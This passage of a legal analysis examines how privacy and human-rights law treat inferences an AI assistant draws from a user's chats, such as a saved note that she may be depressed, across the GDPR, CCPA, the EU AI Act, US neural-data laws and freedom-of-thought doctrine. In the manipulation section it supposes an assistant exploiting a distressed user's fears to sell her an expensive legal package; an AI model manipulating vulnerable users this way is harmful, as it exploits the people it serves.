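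Wachter and Mittelstadt thought the right to correction did not extend to opinions and assessments. Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, reply that this misreads the rulings, since the judges in *Nowak* applied the right to an examiner's comments. They argue that if people can correct a human's assessment of them, they must also be able to correct a machine's. They accept that nobody can use the right to rewrite a legal analysis like the one in *YS*, or to make others change a value judgment.

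Häuselmann and Custers seem to have the better reading of the law, but they also explain why the right may achieve little. They conclude from earlier cases that a person must offer objectively verifiable evidence. This is easy for a date of birth but much harder for an inference:

- Nobody can check a prediction until the event happens or fails to happen.
- Emotions are subjective, so a person may know that a label is wrong without being able to prove it.
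- Many people never learn what a company has inferred about them.

Mara has seen her note, and a doctor could assess whether she is depressed. But a doctor's letter would give the provider more health information than the note does, and would be weak evidence of how she felt six weeks earlier. In *Deldits* (2025), a case about a refugee's gender in a Hungarian register, the CJEU held that an authority could ask only for reasonably necessary evidence and could not require proof of surgery. By analogy, a provider should not demand a psychiatric report before correcting a guess its software made from a few messages. Mara could also ask the provider to add that the medicine was her sister's. While the provider checked her objection, she could require it to stop most uses of the note.

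In Germany, Mara would do better to demand deletion. If the provider has no valid exception for health data, it must erase the note whether or not the note is true, so she doesn't have to prove anything about her mood.

California's right to delete may not cover inferences. It applies to information a business collected "from" the consumer, while the right to correct applies to inaccurate information the business maintains "about" her, which should include inferences. The Attorney General relied on this difference in wording to give consumers access to inferences, and a company could rely on it to refuse to delete them. This matters little for a saved memory while the provider offers a delete button, but it could matter for a safety score. If a company refuses to correct health information, California's rules let the consumer add a statement of up to 250 words about each disputed item.

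### Inferences that nobody stores

Suppose the assistant saved no note but answered Mara more gently because her messages suggested she was unhappy. The model's activations may have contained an estimate of her mood while it was writing the reply, but any such estimate then disappeared.

The GDPR covers using personal data as well as storing it, so inferring a user's mood from her messages is processing even if nothing is kept afterward. But her rights are then much harder to apply, because she cannot get a copy of an estimate that no longer exists or ask the company to correct it.

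It is also unclear whether the estimate was ever personal data in its own right, and the CJEU has not decided the question. The estimate affected the reply she received, which counts in her favor under *Nowak*. But it consisted of numbers that nobody read, and turning them into a statement about her would have required a tool such as a probe. A provider would find it hard to deny having information about its users' moods if it monitored them with probes, and easier if it never looked.

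In the California opinion's closest example, a business works out a customer's nine-digit zip code to make a delivery and then deletes it. The Attorney General thought the customer would have no right to see the zip code, because the business had not used it to predict anything about her. An estimate of Mara's mood is different because it is a prediction about her. But the opinion concerns inferences that a business "holds", so a request for one that had been deleted would probably fail. A later amendment to the CCPA recognizes that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, which supports requests about trained models more than requests about a temporary calculation.

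Colorado's privacy rules come closest to answering this question directly. They generally require consent for "sensitive data inferences", including inferences about mental health. A company doesn't need an adult's consent if, among other conditions, the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and the company deletes both the inference and the underlying personal data within 24 hours. A chatbot that keeps the conversation in the user's history would not meet the deletion condition, even if it deleted the inference immediately.

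| What exists | Under the GDPR | Under the CCPA |
|---|---|---|
| A saved note that Mara "may be depressed" | Personal data and very probably health data | Personal information that she can see; deletion right uncertain |
| A safety score linked to her account | Personal data; health data if it suggests an illness | Probably hers to see if the company uses it to predict her behavior |
| An estimate that exists only during a reply | Making it is processing; its own status is unsettled | Probably nothing for her to see |
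| Chats from which someone could infer depression | Personal data and probably health data | Personal information, whether or not anyone draws the inference |

A reasonable argument for leaving passing inferences unregulated is that people adjust to one another's moods all the time, and an assistant that could not do so would be worse at helping someone in distress. But a passing inference can also affect which products an assistant recommends, as in Holmov and colleagues' travel example. Access and correction rights do little about this, because no record exists for the user to request.

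### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data, because people have weaker rights over them than over information they provide themselves. They argue that the CJEU has used data protection law mainly to control what goes into a decision, and has left people to challenge the conclusion under other laws, if any apply. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of their work, *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2018), gives susceptibility to depression as an example of what others can infer from a person's social media use.

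They propose a new right that would apply to "high-risk inferences". Before drawing such inferences on a large scale, a company would have to explain:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable. In Mara's case, the provider would have to explain why questions about custody are a fair basis for a conclusion about her health, and give evidence of how often such notes are right. A detector as weak as the one Sehgal and colleagues tested on ordinary ChatGPT histories would be hard to defend.

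The proposal is not entirely clear about which inferences are high-risk. In their introduction, Wachter and Mittelstadt include any inference that invades privacy or damages a reputation, *or* that is hard to verify and used for important decisions. Later in the article, they join these two conditions with "and". Mara's note invades her privacy, so it would qualify under the broader definition, but it might not qualify under the narrower one as long as it affected only the tone of the answers she received.

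Häuselmann and Custers argue that the existing accuracy principle should require greater accuracy where mistakes can do more harm, so a guess that affects a loan would need to be much more accurate than a film recommendation. This would achieve some of what Wachter and Mittelstadt want without a new right. However, Häuselmann and Custers admit that the principle sets no specific levels of accuracy, which leaves companies and courts without a clear standard.

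A more basic objection is that inferring things from information someone has willingly shared may not violate her privacy. The philosophy article *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses an "Inference Principle", under which a person who waives her privacy over some information also waives it over whatever others infer from it. The principle is plausible when a friend notices that Mara sounds tired. It is less convincing when a company can combine six weeks of her messages, because Mara cannot foresee what they will reveal together. The principle also doesn't show that the company may store the conclusion or use it to sell her something.

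Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote about systems such as credit scoring, which draw the same kind of inference about many people. But a general-purpose assistant with a memory feature can save almost any statement about a user, so its provider cannot justify each one in advance. The provider could instead justify rules for whole categories, such as saving nothing about mental health unless the user asks.

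The EU has not adopted the proposed right, but the CJEU ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. This can give the person a right to contest the score and have a human review it. That right applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it would not help Mara with a note that only made the assistant more sympathetic.

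### The EU ban on emotion recognition

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for the ban: the systems are unreliable because emotions vary between cultures, situations and individuals, and workers and students have little power to refuse them.

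The ban's wording does not limit how a system infers an emotion. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published that same month, limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioral characteristics. The Commission took this limit from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", so that the ban would match the Act's other rules on such systems.

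The ban would generally not apply if Mara's employer in Germany used software to look for signs of unhappiness in the words she typed to a workplace assistant. It would apply if the software judged her mood from her typing rhythm, face or voice. An employer could therefore be allowed to analyze the transcript of a spoken conversation but not her tone of voice.

The European Commission interprets other parts of the ban broadly. "Workplace" includes remote work and job applications, and the medical exception does not permit general monitoring of stress. The Commission's guidelines are less clear about illness. The Commission lists detecting whether someone is sick among its examples of what is not emotion recognition, yet it discusses systems that detect depression and burnout at work under the limits of the medical exception. An employer that used voice analysis to look for depression could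 argue that it was detecting an illness, but it would be taking a serious legal risk.

There are good reasons to extend the ban to text, since guesses about mood from typed words are also unreliable and employees have no more power to refuse them. But almost any modern assistant responds to the emotional tone of a message, and a broad ban might cover a tool that warns an employee that her email sounds angry. The guidelines are not legally binding, so the CJEU could still adopt a wider reading. Until it does, companies will probably follow the Commission's.

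The EU AI Act generally allows even biometric emotion recognition outside work and education, though it classifies it as high-risk and requires companies to tell people about it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that a system the Act does not ban may still be illegal under the GDPR. An employer that recorded which workers seemed depressed from their messages would need a valid reason to process health data. Consent would rarely be enough, because employees may feel unable to refuse.

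### Manipulation and vulnerable users

Two other bans in the AI Act do not depend on biometric data, so they can apply to an ordinary chat. One covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* gives the example of services designed to manipulate users into substantial financial commitments.

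These bans have also applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to impose fines since August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

Suppose an assistant used Mara's note to choose the nights when she seemed most desperate, then told her falsely that she would lose custody unless she bought an expensive legal package. That could well be illegal manipulation, especially if she spent money she needed for a lawyer. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would be harder to apply. Depression can be a disability, but the Act's preamble refers to a definition based on long-term impairments, and six weeks of poor sleep might not qualify. Showing her a mattress advertisement would probably break neither ban, because the harm would be too small. It might still break the GDPR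 if the provider used her health data without her explicit consent to choose it.

### If the other parent draws the inference

Most of these rules restrict the provider, but the other parent's lawyer could reach the same conclusion from Mara's chats without seeing the note. California's CCPA applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, which exclude many law firms, and it does not prevent a business from exercising or defending legal claims.

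In Germany, the GDPR would apply to the lawyer, but one of its exceptions allows the use of health data when necessary for a legal claim. The lawyer would still have to use the data fairly and keep it secure. In either place, Mara's best response would be to challenge the conclusion in court, where the judge could ask what evidence supports it.

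## What neural data laws cover, and why chats usually fall outside them

Since 2024, several US states have given special protection to neural data, which is information produced by measuring the nervous system. Lawmakers wanted to protect people's thoughts and feelings, but most of these laws focus on data from sensors that pick up activity in the brain or nerves. Mara's assistant learned about her sleep and mood from what she typed, so the laws generally don't cover her chats or the note that she "may be depressed".

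### What sensors and decoders can recover

The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity in the brain through electrodes on the scalp or in the ear. Electromyography (EMG) measures electrical signals in muscles when nerves activate them.

Consumer products now use both EEG and EMG. *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), an overview by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes earbuds launched in February 2026 that use EEG and play sounds intended to deepen sleep. Meta's Neural Band, a wristband that uses EMG, detects an intended movement before it becomes visible, and some users can write a WhatsApp message by tracing letters on a table with a finger. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*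 (2026) reports that other devices predict when people are most likely to be productive and when they should take a break.

Recovering words from the brain is much harder. At the University of Texas at Austin, researchers played 16 hours of stories to a participant while tracking blood flow in the brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). They then trained a model to match the recordings to the text of the stories. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1223* (2024), an analysis of California's neural data bill, reports that when participants later watched silent films, the model's text often described the events accurately. In 2025, the Texas team adapted its model to new people using only about an hour of recordings from each. But the person must still lie in a large scanner, and in the earlier experiments participants could defeat the model by thinking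 about something else.

Implants can recover more. Also in 2025, Stanford researchers decoded inner speech from electrodes in the brains of people with severe paralysis. When participants silently imagined saying set sentences, the system got up to 74% of the words right with a 125,000-word vocabulary. It was much less successful when they thought freely. The researchers also showed that the system could stay locked until the user imagined a passphrase.

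Mara's provider gets her exact words without surgery, a scanner or any training on her brain.

### The first four state laws

*The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025), published by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a US think tank, compares how the first four states to pass neural data laws define neural data.

| State and start date | Nervous system | Inferred data | Must the data be for identification? | Main duties | Enforcement |
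|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August 2024 | Central and peripheral | Not mentioned | Yes | Get consent first; assess risks | Attorney general and district attorneys |
| California, January 2025 | Central and peripheral | Excludes data inferred from nonneural information | No | Limit certain uses if the consumer asks | Attorney general and state privacy agency |
| Montana, October 2025 | Central and peripheral | Excludes physical effects such as movement and breathing rate | No | Give notice and get consent; keep data secure; delete it on request | Attorney general |
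| Connecticut, July 2026 | Central only | Not mentioned | No | Get consent first; assess risks | Attorney general |

Colorado's law may cover very little. It treats neural data as a kind of "biological data", which it covers only if someone uses the data, or intends to use it, for identification. Victory points out that companies do not currently use neural data that way. Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024) report in *Beyond neural data* that lobbying led Colorado's legislators to add the identification requirement.

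Montana added its neural data rules to a genetic privacy law and kept that law's definition of a covered company as one that sells genetic tests to consumers or handles genetic data. A maker of brain-sensing headbands that does neither might not have to comply. Victory suspects that the legislators kept the definition by accident.

In California, a company can collect neural data without asking permission. Consumers get only the CCPA's usual right to limit how the company uses sensitive data to infer things about them. Connecticut is stricter and requires consent. StateScoop's *Connecticut enacts data privacy updates, new law inspired by California’s Delete Act* reports that since July this rule has applied to businesses of any size that process sensitive data. But the rule doesn't cover data from the peripheral nervous system, and Victory doubts that anyone can fully separate that data from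 central nervous system data.

### New laws in 2026

Vermont passed two relevant laws in 2026. The governor signed the first, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (H. 814, 2026), on May 18. It recognizes six rights, including "mental and neural data privacy", freedom of thought and protection from unauthorized access to brain activity. It doesn't define neural data, impose duties on companies or give anyone a way to enforce the rights.

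Vermont's original bill would have required written consent before anyone recorded data from a brain–computer interface, according to Cooley (2026). It would also have allowed consumers to sue and set penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The legislature instead told the state's AI advisory council to recommend definitions and protections by January 15, 2027. A right to "mental" privacy could include inferences from text, but if Mara lived in Vermont, the enacted law would give her no way to make a company delete an inference about her.

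Vermont's second law, a general privacy statute signed in June, will have more practical effect when it starts in January 2028. FPF's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) explains that companies will need consent to process neural data and that the attorney general will enforce the rule. Two other provisions will help chat users more because they don't depend on a sensor. People will be able to see inferences a company has derived from their personal data, and data a company uses to identify someone's mental health condition will get extra protection.

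California's AB 1883 bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect employees' neural data or to recognize, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, according to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026). The governor signed the bill on September 30, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), and it takes effect in January 2027.

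California's ban on inferring emotions isn't limited to brain or biometric data, and the law's definition of a surveillance tool includes systems that collect employees' communications. The ban therefore appears to cover software that scans what Mara types to a workplace assistant for signs of unhappiness. The European Commission thinks the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work does not cover such software. California's law has exceptions for safety and for some aviation and defense work, and the standard penalty is at most $500 per violation. An earlier version would have let workers sue, but legislators removed that provision.

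Other states considered neural data bills. Cooley counted nine bills in six states in the first six weeks of 2026. A Virginia subcommittee halted one of them in February. Some proposed definitions would include information derived from nonneural sources such as behavior, according to Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026). A law with that definition could cover a mood inferred from the way someone types.

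### The MIND Act and the FTC

The proposed Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act (MIND Act) would create a federal definition of neural data and direct the FTC to study how companies collect and use data that can reveal thoughts, emotions and cognitive states. Davis Wright Tremaine found in spring 2026 that the bill had not advanced, and doubted that it would in an election year. Even if Congress passed it, the FTC study alone would not place new limits on companies.

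*Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (Antonopoulos, November 2026) still described the FTC as handling unfair or deceptive practices case by case. That approach works best when a company has broken a promise, and most makers of brain sensors seem to promise little. A 2024 survey by the Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group, found that 29 of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies appeared to have access to customers' neural data with no meaningful limits.

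### Chile's constitution and the Emotiv judgment

In 2021, Chile became the first country whose constitution protects brain activity and information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, later bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv. He complained that the company was keeping recordings of his brain activity on its servers. Emotiv argued that he had accepted its terms and that it had anonymized the data it used for research.

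Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Girardi in August 2023 and ordered Emotiv to delete his data. It held that using the data for research required his specific consent, and that accepting the general terms was not enough. The judgment shows that a court can use a broad constitutional provision to issue an order against a foreign company. But in Germany, the GDPR's rules on consent and erasure might have produced the same result without a special right for the brain.

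The Emotiv case does not support treating every sentence a person types as information derived from brain activity, although a literal reading of that phrase could include it. The case concerned EEG recordings, and Magee and colleagues describe Chile's law as primarily concerned with direct brain data.

### Three ways to tell an assistant the same thing

Suppose Mara types to a chatbot, "Some days I regret becoming a parent." The thought is private, but her message isn't neural data under California's definition, which covers only information "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system" and "not inferred from nonneural information".

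A keyboard records which keys Mara pressed, so her sentence doesn't seem to meet the first part of the definition. The second part rules out the argument that the keyboard indirectly measured the activity of the nerves that moved her fingers. The Assembly committee counted motor activity as nonneural information, along with pupil dilation and breathing rate. It explained that all human behavior results from activity in the nervous system, so without this exclusion any measurement of a person might count as sensitive.

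California also treats the contents of a person's mail, email and text messages as sensitive, unless the business is the intended recipient. Mara's provider is the intended recipient of her prompts, so this category probably doesn't cover them either. Her questions about the medicine fit better under California's health information category.

Suppose a user types nothing revealing, but the assistant infers from her slow typing or flat voice that she is depressed. The software has measured the timing of key presses or a sound, both physical effects of nerve activity, and inferred a mental state from them. California's definition of neural data excludes information inferred from nonneural information in this way. Even a perfectly accurate inference would not be neural data, though it could still be personal information under the CCPA's rules on inferences.

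Finally, suppose Mara wears a wristband and writes the sentence about regretting parenthood by moving her finger. The band uses electromyography (EMG) to turn the electrical signals in her wrist into text, which it sends to the assistant. This case is harder because EMG falls between two of the committee's categories. The committee regarded a measurement as neural if it detected nerve activity through its effects on the immediate surroundings, but regarded movement itself as nonneural. EMG measures muscles at the moment nerves activate them. A band that detects an intention before the finger visibly moves seems closer to measuring the nerve than to filming the hand, so California's definition probably covers the signal.

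It may also cover the text, since the band generated it by measuring her nervous system. If so, the same sentence would be neural data if she wrote it with the band but not if she typed it. Even then, her right to limit the use of sensitive data might not apply unless the assistant went on to analyze her mood, because the company can turn finger movements into letters without inferring anything about her character or health.

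The other three states would probably reach these results:

| | Typed confession | Mood inferred from typing or voice | Wristband signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered only if the company uses it to identify her |
| Montana | Not covered | Not covered | Possibly covered, if the company also handles genetic data |
| Connecticut | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered, because it comes from the peripheral system |

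Neural data laws also offer little protection when an opponent in court seeks the data. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that labeling a device's output "not a medical diagnosis" would not stop a court from subpoenaing it in a custody case. If Mara bought EEG earbuds to help her sleep, the other parent could ask for the recordings as well as the chats.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

In November 2025, the 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It covers neural data and nonneural data that can be used to infer mental states. The Recommendation calls on governments to require explicit consent or another legal basis before anyone collects or shares either kind, except in life-threatening medical emergencies. It also calls on them to stop employers from using such data for purposes that workers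 have not agreed to.

A chat log fits the literal description, because a model can use it to infer a user's mood. But the guide that UNESCO's Canadian, German and British national commissions wrote to the Recommendation gives only eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance as examples, all of which come from sensors. A government could therefore adopt rules for headsets and smartwatches, leave out chatbots, and reasonably claim to have followed the Recommendation.

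The Recommendation is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy explains, so Mara could not use it to make a provider delete anything. It could still support an argument about how to apply existing laws such as the GDPR, or influence new ones, as UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI did when it partly inspired the EU's AI Act. It may have less influence in the United States, which announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

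### Should brain data have their own law?

People who want separate rules for brain data argue that a person has less control over what a brain recording reveals. Mara can choose not to type something, or rewrite it before sending, but she cannot edit an EEG signal in the same way, and she may not know what a company could learn from it. Colorado's legislators noted in their findings that people who agree to a limited use may not know what information they are sharing or how much. A company could also keep a recording until better software can interpret it.

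A chat log can also reveal things the user did not mean to share, and better models may find more in it later. But the user at least knows what words she typed, whereas she may not know what a recording of her brain contains. This is a good reason to be especially careful with brain recordings, even though today's consumer devices recover much less than a laboratory implant.

Magee and colleagues accept that brain data need strong protection but think laws that cover only brain data leave out equally revealing information. They cite research that used EEG, eye tracking or heart rate data to predict traits such as personality, drug use and mental health conditions. They propose protecting "cognitive biometric data", which includes neural data and any other biometric or biosensor data that someone could use to infer mental states. Companies would need explicit consent and would have to limit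 what they use the data for, keep it secure, and let people see, correct and delete it. Farahany also supports a broader right to "cognitive liberty", which would protect people's control over their own minds.

Victory argues that neural data laws exaggerate what the technology can do and encourage "neuroessentialism", the belief that brain data are fundamentally different from other sensitive data. He notes that browsing history can also give clues to what someone thinks or feels. He wants lawmakers to specify which uses or outcomes worry them.

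In *Beyond neural data*, a World Economic Forum article, Pintarelli and Oxley propose regulating harmful inferences about mental and health states, whatever data they come from. Oxley runs Synchron, a company that makes brain implants, so he has a commercial interest in rules that do not single out the brain. Their proposal would still protect Mara more than the one from Magee and colleagues, whose definition requires biometric or biosensor data and so might include her typing rhythm but probably not her words. Magee and colleagues considered the wider term "mental data", which covers any data that can reveal a mental state, but thought their own definition would give lawmakers a clearer standard.

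Clarity is also the best argument against the broader proposals. A company can check whether its product measures the nervous system, although even this can be difficult, as with EMG. It is much harder to know whether a shopping list or a joke could reveal depression, and the answer may change with each new model. A law that treated all such data as sensitive could add to the consent requests that people already click through. Magee and colleagues reply that laws on biometric identification have similar uncertainties, and that regulators can reduce them by issuing guidance. Guidance works better for a limited set of sensors than for everything people write.

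But the narrower laws protect the same fact differently depending on how a company learned it. If EEG earbuds recorded that Mara woke at 4 a.m., California would probably treat the recording as neural data. If she typed "I woke at 4 again", it would not treat her message as neural data, even though the message might also include why she woke. A company could avoid the rules for brain data by estimating her stress from her voice or heart rate instead.

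California's AB 1883 uses both approaches. It bans employers from collecting neural data, including brain recordings they might learn to interpret later. It also bans them from inferring emotions, whether from a brain signal or an email. Because legislators named a particular inference and setting, they didn't have to decide which kinds of data are mental. A similar rule for consumer chatbots could bar providers from using inferred depression to choose advertisements while still letting an assistant respond kindly to someone who is upset.

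## Whether human rights law protects thoughts shared with a machine

Most neural data laws protect what a sensor picks up from Mara's brain but not what she types. Human rights treaties protect thought, however someone else learns of it, and their protection of inner thought is absolute. But once Mara types a thought to an AI assistant, it may count as expression, which governments can restrict for good reasons. No international court appears to have decided whether messages to a chatbot are protected as thought or only as expression.

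### An absolute right and a qualified one

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that more than 170 countries have joined, gives everyone "freedom of thought, conscience and religion". Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, uses the same words. Both let governments restrict how people manifest a religion or belief, for instance to protect public safety, but neither allows restrictions on thinking. Lawyers call the inner realm of thought the *forum internum* and the outer realm of speech and action the *forum externum*.

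The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, reads Article 18 as protecting freedom of thought on all matters and allowing no limits on it. *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief on AI from ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, adds that states cannot suspend the article even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The European Convention is weaker here because Article 9 is not among the rights it bars governments from ever suspending.

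The right to respect for private life and correspondence, in Article 8 of the Convention, is qualified. A public authority may interfere with it if the law allows this and the interference is necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as preventing crime. Judges therefore weigh the intrusion against the reason for it. If German police had good evidence that Mara planned to abduct her child, a warrant limited to her chats about travel could well satisfy Article 8. If those chats counted as inner thought, no evidence could justify reading them.

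*Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021) was the first detailed attempt within the UN to say what this absolute right covers. Shaheed was then Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, an independent expert who reports to member states. He found that more than 100 national constitutions recognize freedom of thought but courts rarely apply it. The Human Rights Committee and the European Court of Human Rights have usually decided cases about freedom of thought under other rights.

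### What the absolute right contains

The first element is that nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts. In *Sinan Işık v. Turkey* (2010), the European Court found that Turkey had violated Article 9 by including a box for the holder's religion on identity cards. Leaving the box blank did not solve the problem, because officials could still infer something from that.

States also may not punish people for their thoughts, including fantasies and intentions they never carry out. Shaheed argues that this applies even when the authorities are wrong about what someone thinks. On this view, an official who penalized Mara for a belief that software had wrongly inferred from her chats would still violate the rule.

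The third element is protection against certain ways of changing people's thoughts, such as threats, direct interference with the brain, and manipulation. In *Mockutė v. Lithuania* (2018), the European Court found a violation after doctors at a psychiatric hospital pressed a patient to give up her spiritual beliefs. Ordinary persuasion is allowed, but it is hard to say where it becomes manipulation. Shaheed suggests considering whether the person consented, whether a reasonable person would have noticed the influence, how unequal the two sides were, and whether the influence caused harm. The second and third factors would count against an assistant that secretly used Mara's fears about custody to steer her, but not against one that openly gave her advice she disliked.

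Some people Shaheed consulted thought states should also have a duty to create good conditions for thinking, such as education and access to information. Others warned that a government could use such a duty as an excuse to control what people read.

International law does not define "thought", so it is unclear whether the term includes moods that an AI system infers. Shaheed reports that the legal scholar Nita Farahany distinguishes thoughts, which have rich content, from emotions and preferences. On that view, "Some days I regret becoming a parent" expresses a thought, but Mara's low mood is not one, so Article 18 might not cover it even if she told nobody. Others reject the distinction because emotions influence what people think.

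### Does typing a thought turn it into expression?

One argument for treating Mara's message as expression rather than inner thought is that she put the thought into words and sent it to a company, whose system answered and whose staff might read it. The treaties protect inner thought absolutely partly because a thought by itself harms nobody, whereas a message can be part of a fraud or a threat. If every chat counted as inner thought, police could not lawfully have read Darren Zhou's months of messages about murdering his former girlfriend, even with a warrant. Shaheed himself warns that giving some forms of expression absolute protection would cause complications in the justice system. He adds that diaries and search histories already have qualified protection as private information.

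However, people often write in order to think. Mara may not know whether she wants sole custody until she has described the problem several ways. Canada's Supreme Court observed in *R. v. Sharpe* (2001) that many thoughts become complete only when people express them. ODIHR warns against treating freedom of thought as passive, because thinking is an activity. Shaheed reports growing support for the idea that a diary or a search history can be part of a person's thought, and cites research on people, including some with dementia, who use their phones as a substitute for memory.

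In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he looks up a museum's address, they argued, the notebook does the job that memory does for other people, so it is part of his mind. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) applies this theory to generative AI, arguing that a system someone repeatedly uses to develop ideas may, under some conditions, take part in that person's thinking.

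Mara's assistant fits the theory only partly. Otto always has his notebook with him and trusts it without question. Mara might rely on a list of court dates in the same way, but she can doubt the assistant's advice, and she didn't write the note that she "may be depressed". Unlike a notebook, the assistant also sends its contents to a company and changes when the company updates it. If it were part of her mind, even a routine update might interfere with her freedom of thought. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* comes close to this view in describing constraints on such systems as "interventions in cognition" for some users. A provider would have to investigate how users think to identify the ones affected, which would create another privacy problem.

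German courts have had to draw a similar line, because the constitution protects a core of private life that the state may never enter. In 1989, the Federal Constitutional Court considered the diary-like notes of a man convicted of murder. Four judges thought that by writing his thoughts down, he had released them from the inner area he controlled. The other four thought the notes belonged to the protected core. A tie was not enough to find a violation, so the conviction stood.

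In 2011, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a secret police recording of a murder suspect talking to himself in his car could not be used as evidence, partly because such talk is fleeting and close to thinking aloud. Mara's chats resemble the diary more than the talk in the car, because she makes a lasting record, addresses it to a system that replies, and leaves a copy with a company. A German criminal court would therefore probably not give all her chats absolute protection, though it might protect some very intimate passages.

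In October 2021, soon after Shaheed's report, the Nordic-Baltic countries' *Nordic-Baltic Statement on freedom of religion and belief* (2021) described the overlap between thought and expression as especially underdeveloped. ODIHR still treated it as an open question four years later. It lists factors that scholars have proposed for deciding when information about a person's mind needs absolute protection:

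- how severely the interference affects the person;
- how important it is to keep that kind of information private, as with political opinions or sexual orientation;
- whether the method bypasses the person's control over her thoughts;
- whether she is especially vulnerable, for instance because she is a child or in custody.

The third factor mostly counts against Mara, because she chose her words. The others could have counted in her favor if, for example, she had written from a psychiatric ward. A test like this is more realistic than treating all chats alike, but it brings back some of the weighing that an absolute right is supposed to rule out.

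Chats treated as expression would still be protected. In *Sharpe*, the Canadian court created an exception to a ban on possessing child sexual abuse material for writings and drawings that people make alone and keep entirely to themselves. The court relied on a right that the government can limit, so a qualified right can still strongly protect a diary. Judges applying Article 8 could likewise require a very good reason before anyone reads chats in which a person is working out what she thinks.

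The ban on punishing thoughts can also apply after the police have lawfully read a chat. Ryan Schaefer's questions to ChatGPT helped show that he had smashed cars, and the court punished him for the damage. Punishing someone for typing a violent fantasy, with no threat or preparation, would be much closer to punishing the thought.

Inferences complicate the matter because they concern something the user did not express. ODIHR says that revealing an unexpressed thought without the person's consent "runs counter to the essence of freedom of thought". This suggests that the note about depression has a better claim to absolute protection than the messages it was inferred from. But judges infer intentions from people's words in murder trials, so inference cannot always be a violation. The claim would be strongest if a state used software to search many people's chats for hidden beliefs and then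 penalized anyone it flagged.

### Thoughts and records under the US Constitution

The United States has ratified the Covenant but declared that its main articles are not directly enforceable in American courts. In California, Mara would therefore have to rely mostly on the Constitution. The most relevant parts are the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, the Fifth Amendment's rule on self-incrimination, and the First Amendment.

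Under the Fifth Amendment, nobody "shall be compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". This protects people from having to make incriminating statements, but nobody compelled Mara to type hers. In *Boyd v. United States* (1886), the Supreme Court treated a demand for private papers as a form of compelled testimony. The Court abandoned most of that reasoning in *Fisher v. United States* (1976), which held that the privilege does not protect the contents of papers that someone created voluntarily. In 1994, a federal judge applied the newer rule to personal diaries and ordered Senator Bob Packwood to give his to the Senate's ethics committee.

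The Fifth Amendment can protect the act of handing something over. By producing a document, a person may admit that it exists, that she has it and that it is genuine. State supreme courts disagree about whether similar reasoning lets a suspect refuse to reveal a phone's passcode. But if the police get Mara's chats from the provider with a warrant, she doesn't have to do or say anything. The privilege would not help much in her custody case either, because depression is not a crime. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court likewise said the right not to incriminate oneself does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents obtained under a warrant.

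*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) comes closer to protecting thought. Police searching Robert Stanley's home for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of film, and a jury convicted him of possessing obscene material. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that giving government "the power to control men's minds" was contrary to the country's constitutional heritage.

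Shaheed cites *Stanley* as recognizing mental privacy, but the Court held only that the state may not punish someone for having obscene material at home. It did not say that the state could never learn what that person read or thought. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court refused to extend the rule to child sexual abuse images, because states have a strong interest in protecting the children who appear in them.

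The principle later helped Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer. In chats with people he met on a fetish website, he had discussed kidnapping, killing and eating women he knew. A jury convicted him of conspiracy, but the trial judge overturned the verdict. In 2015, a federal appeals court agreed with the judge because prosecutors had not proved that the chats were more than fantasy. The court cited *Stanley* and refused to let the government punish thoughts instead of actions. The principle did not stop prosecutors from reading the chats and showing them to the jury.

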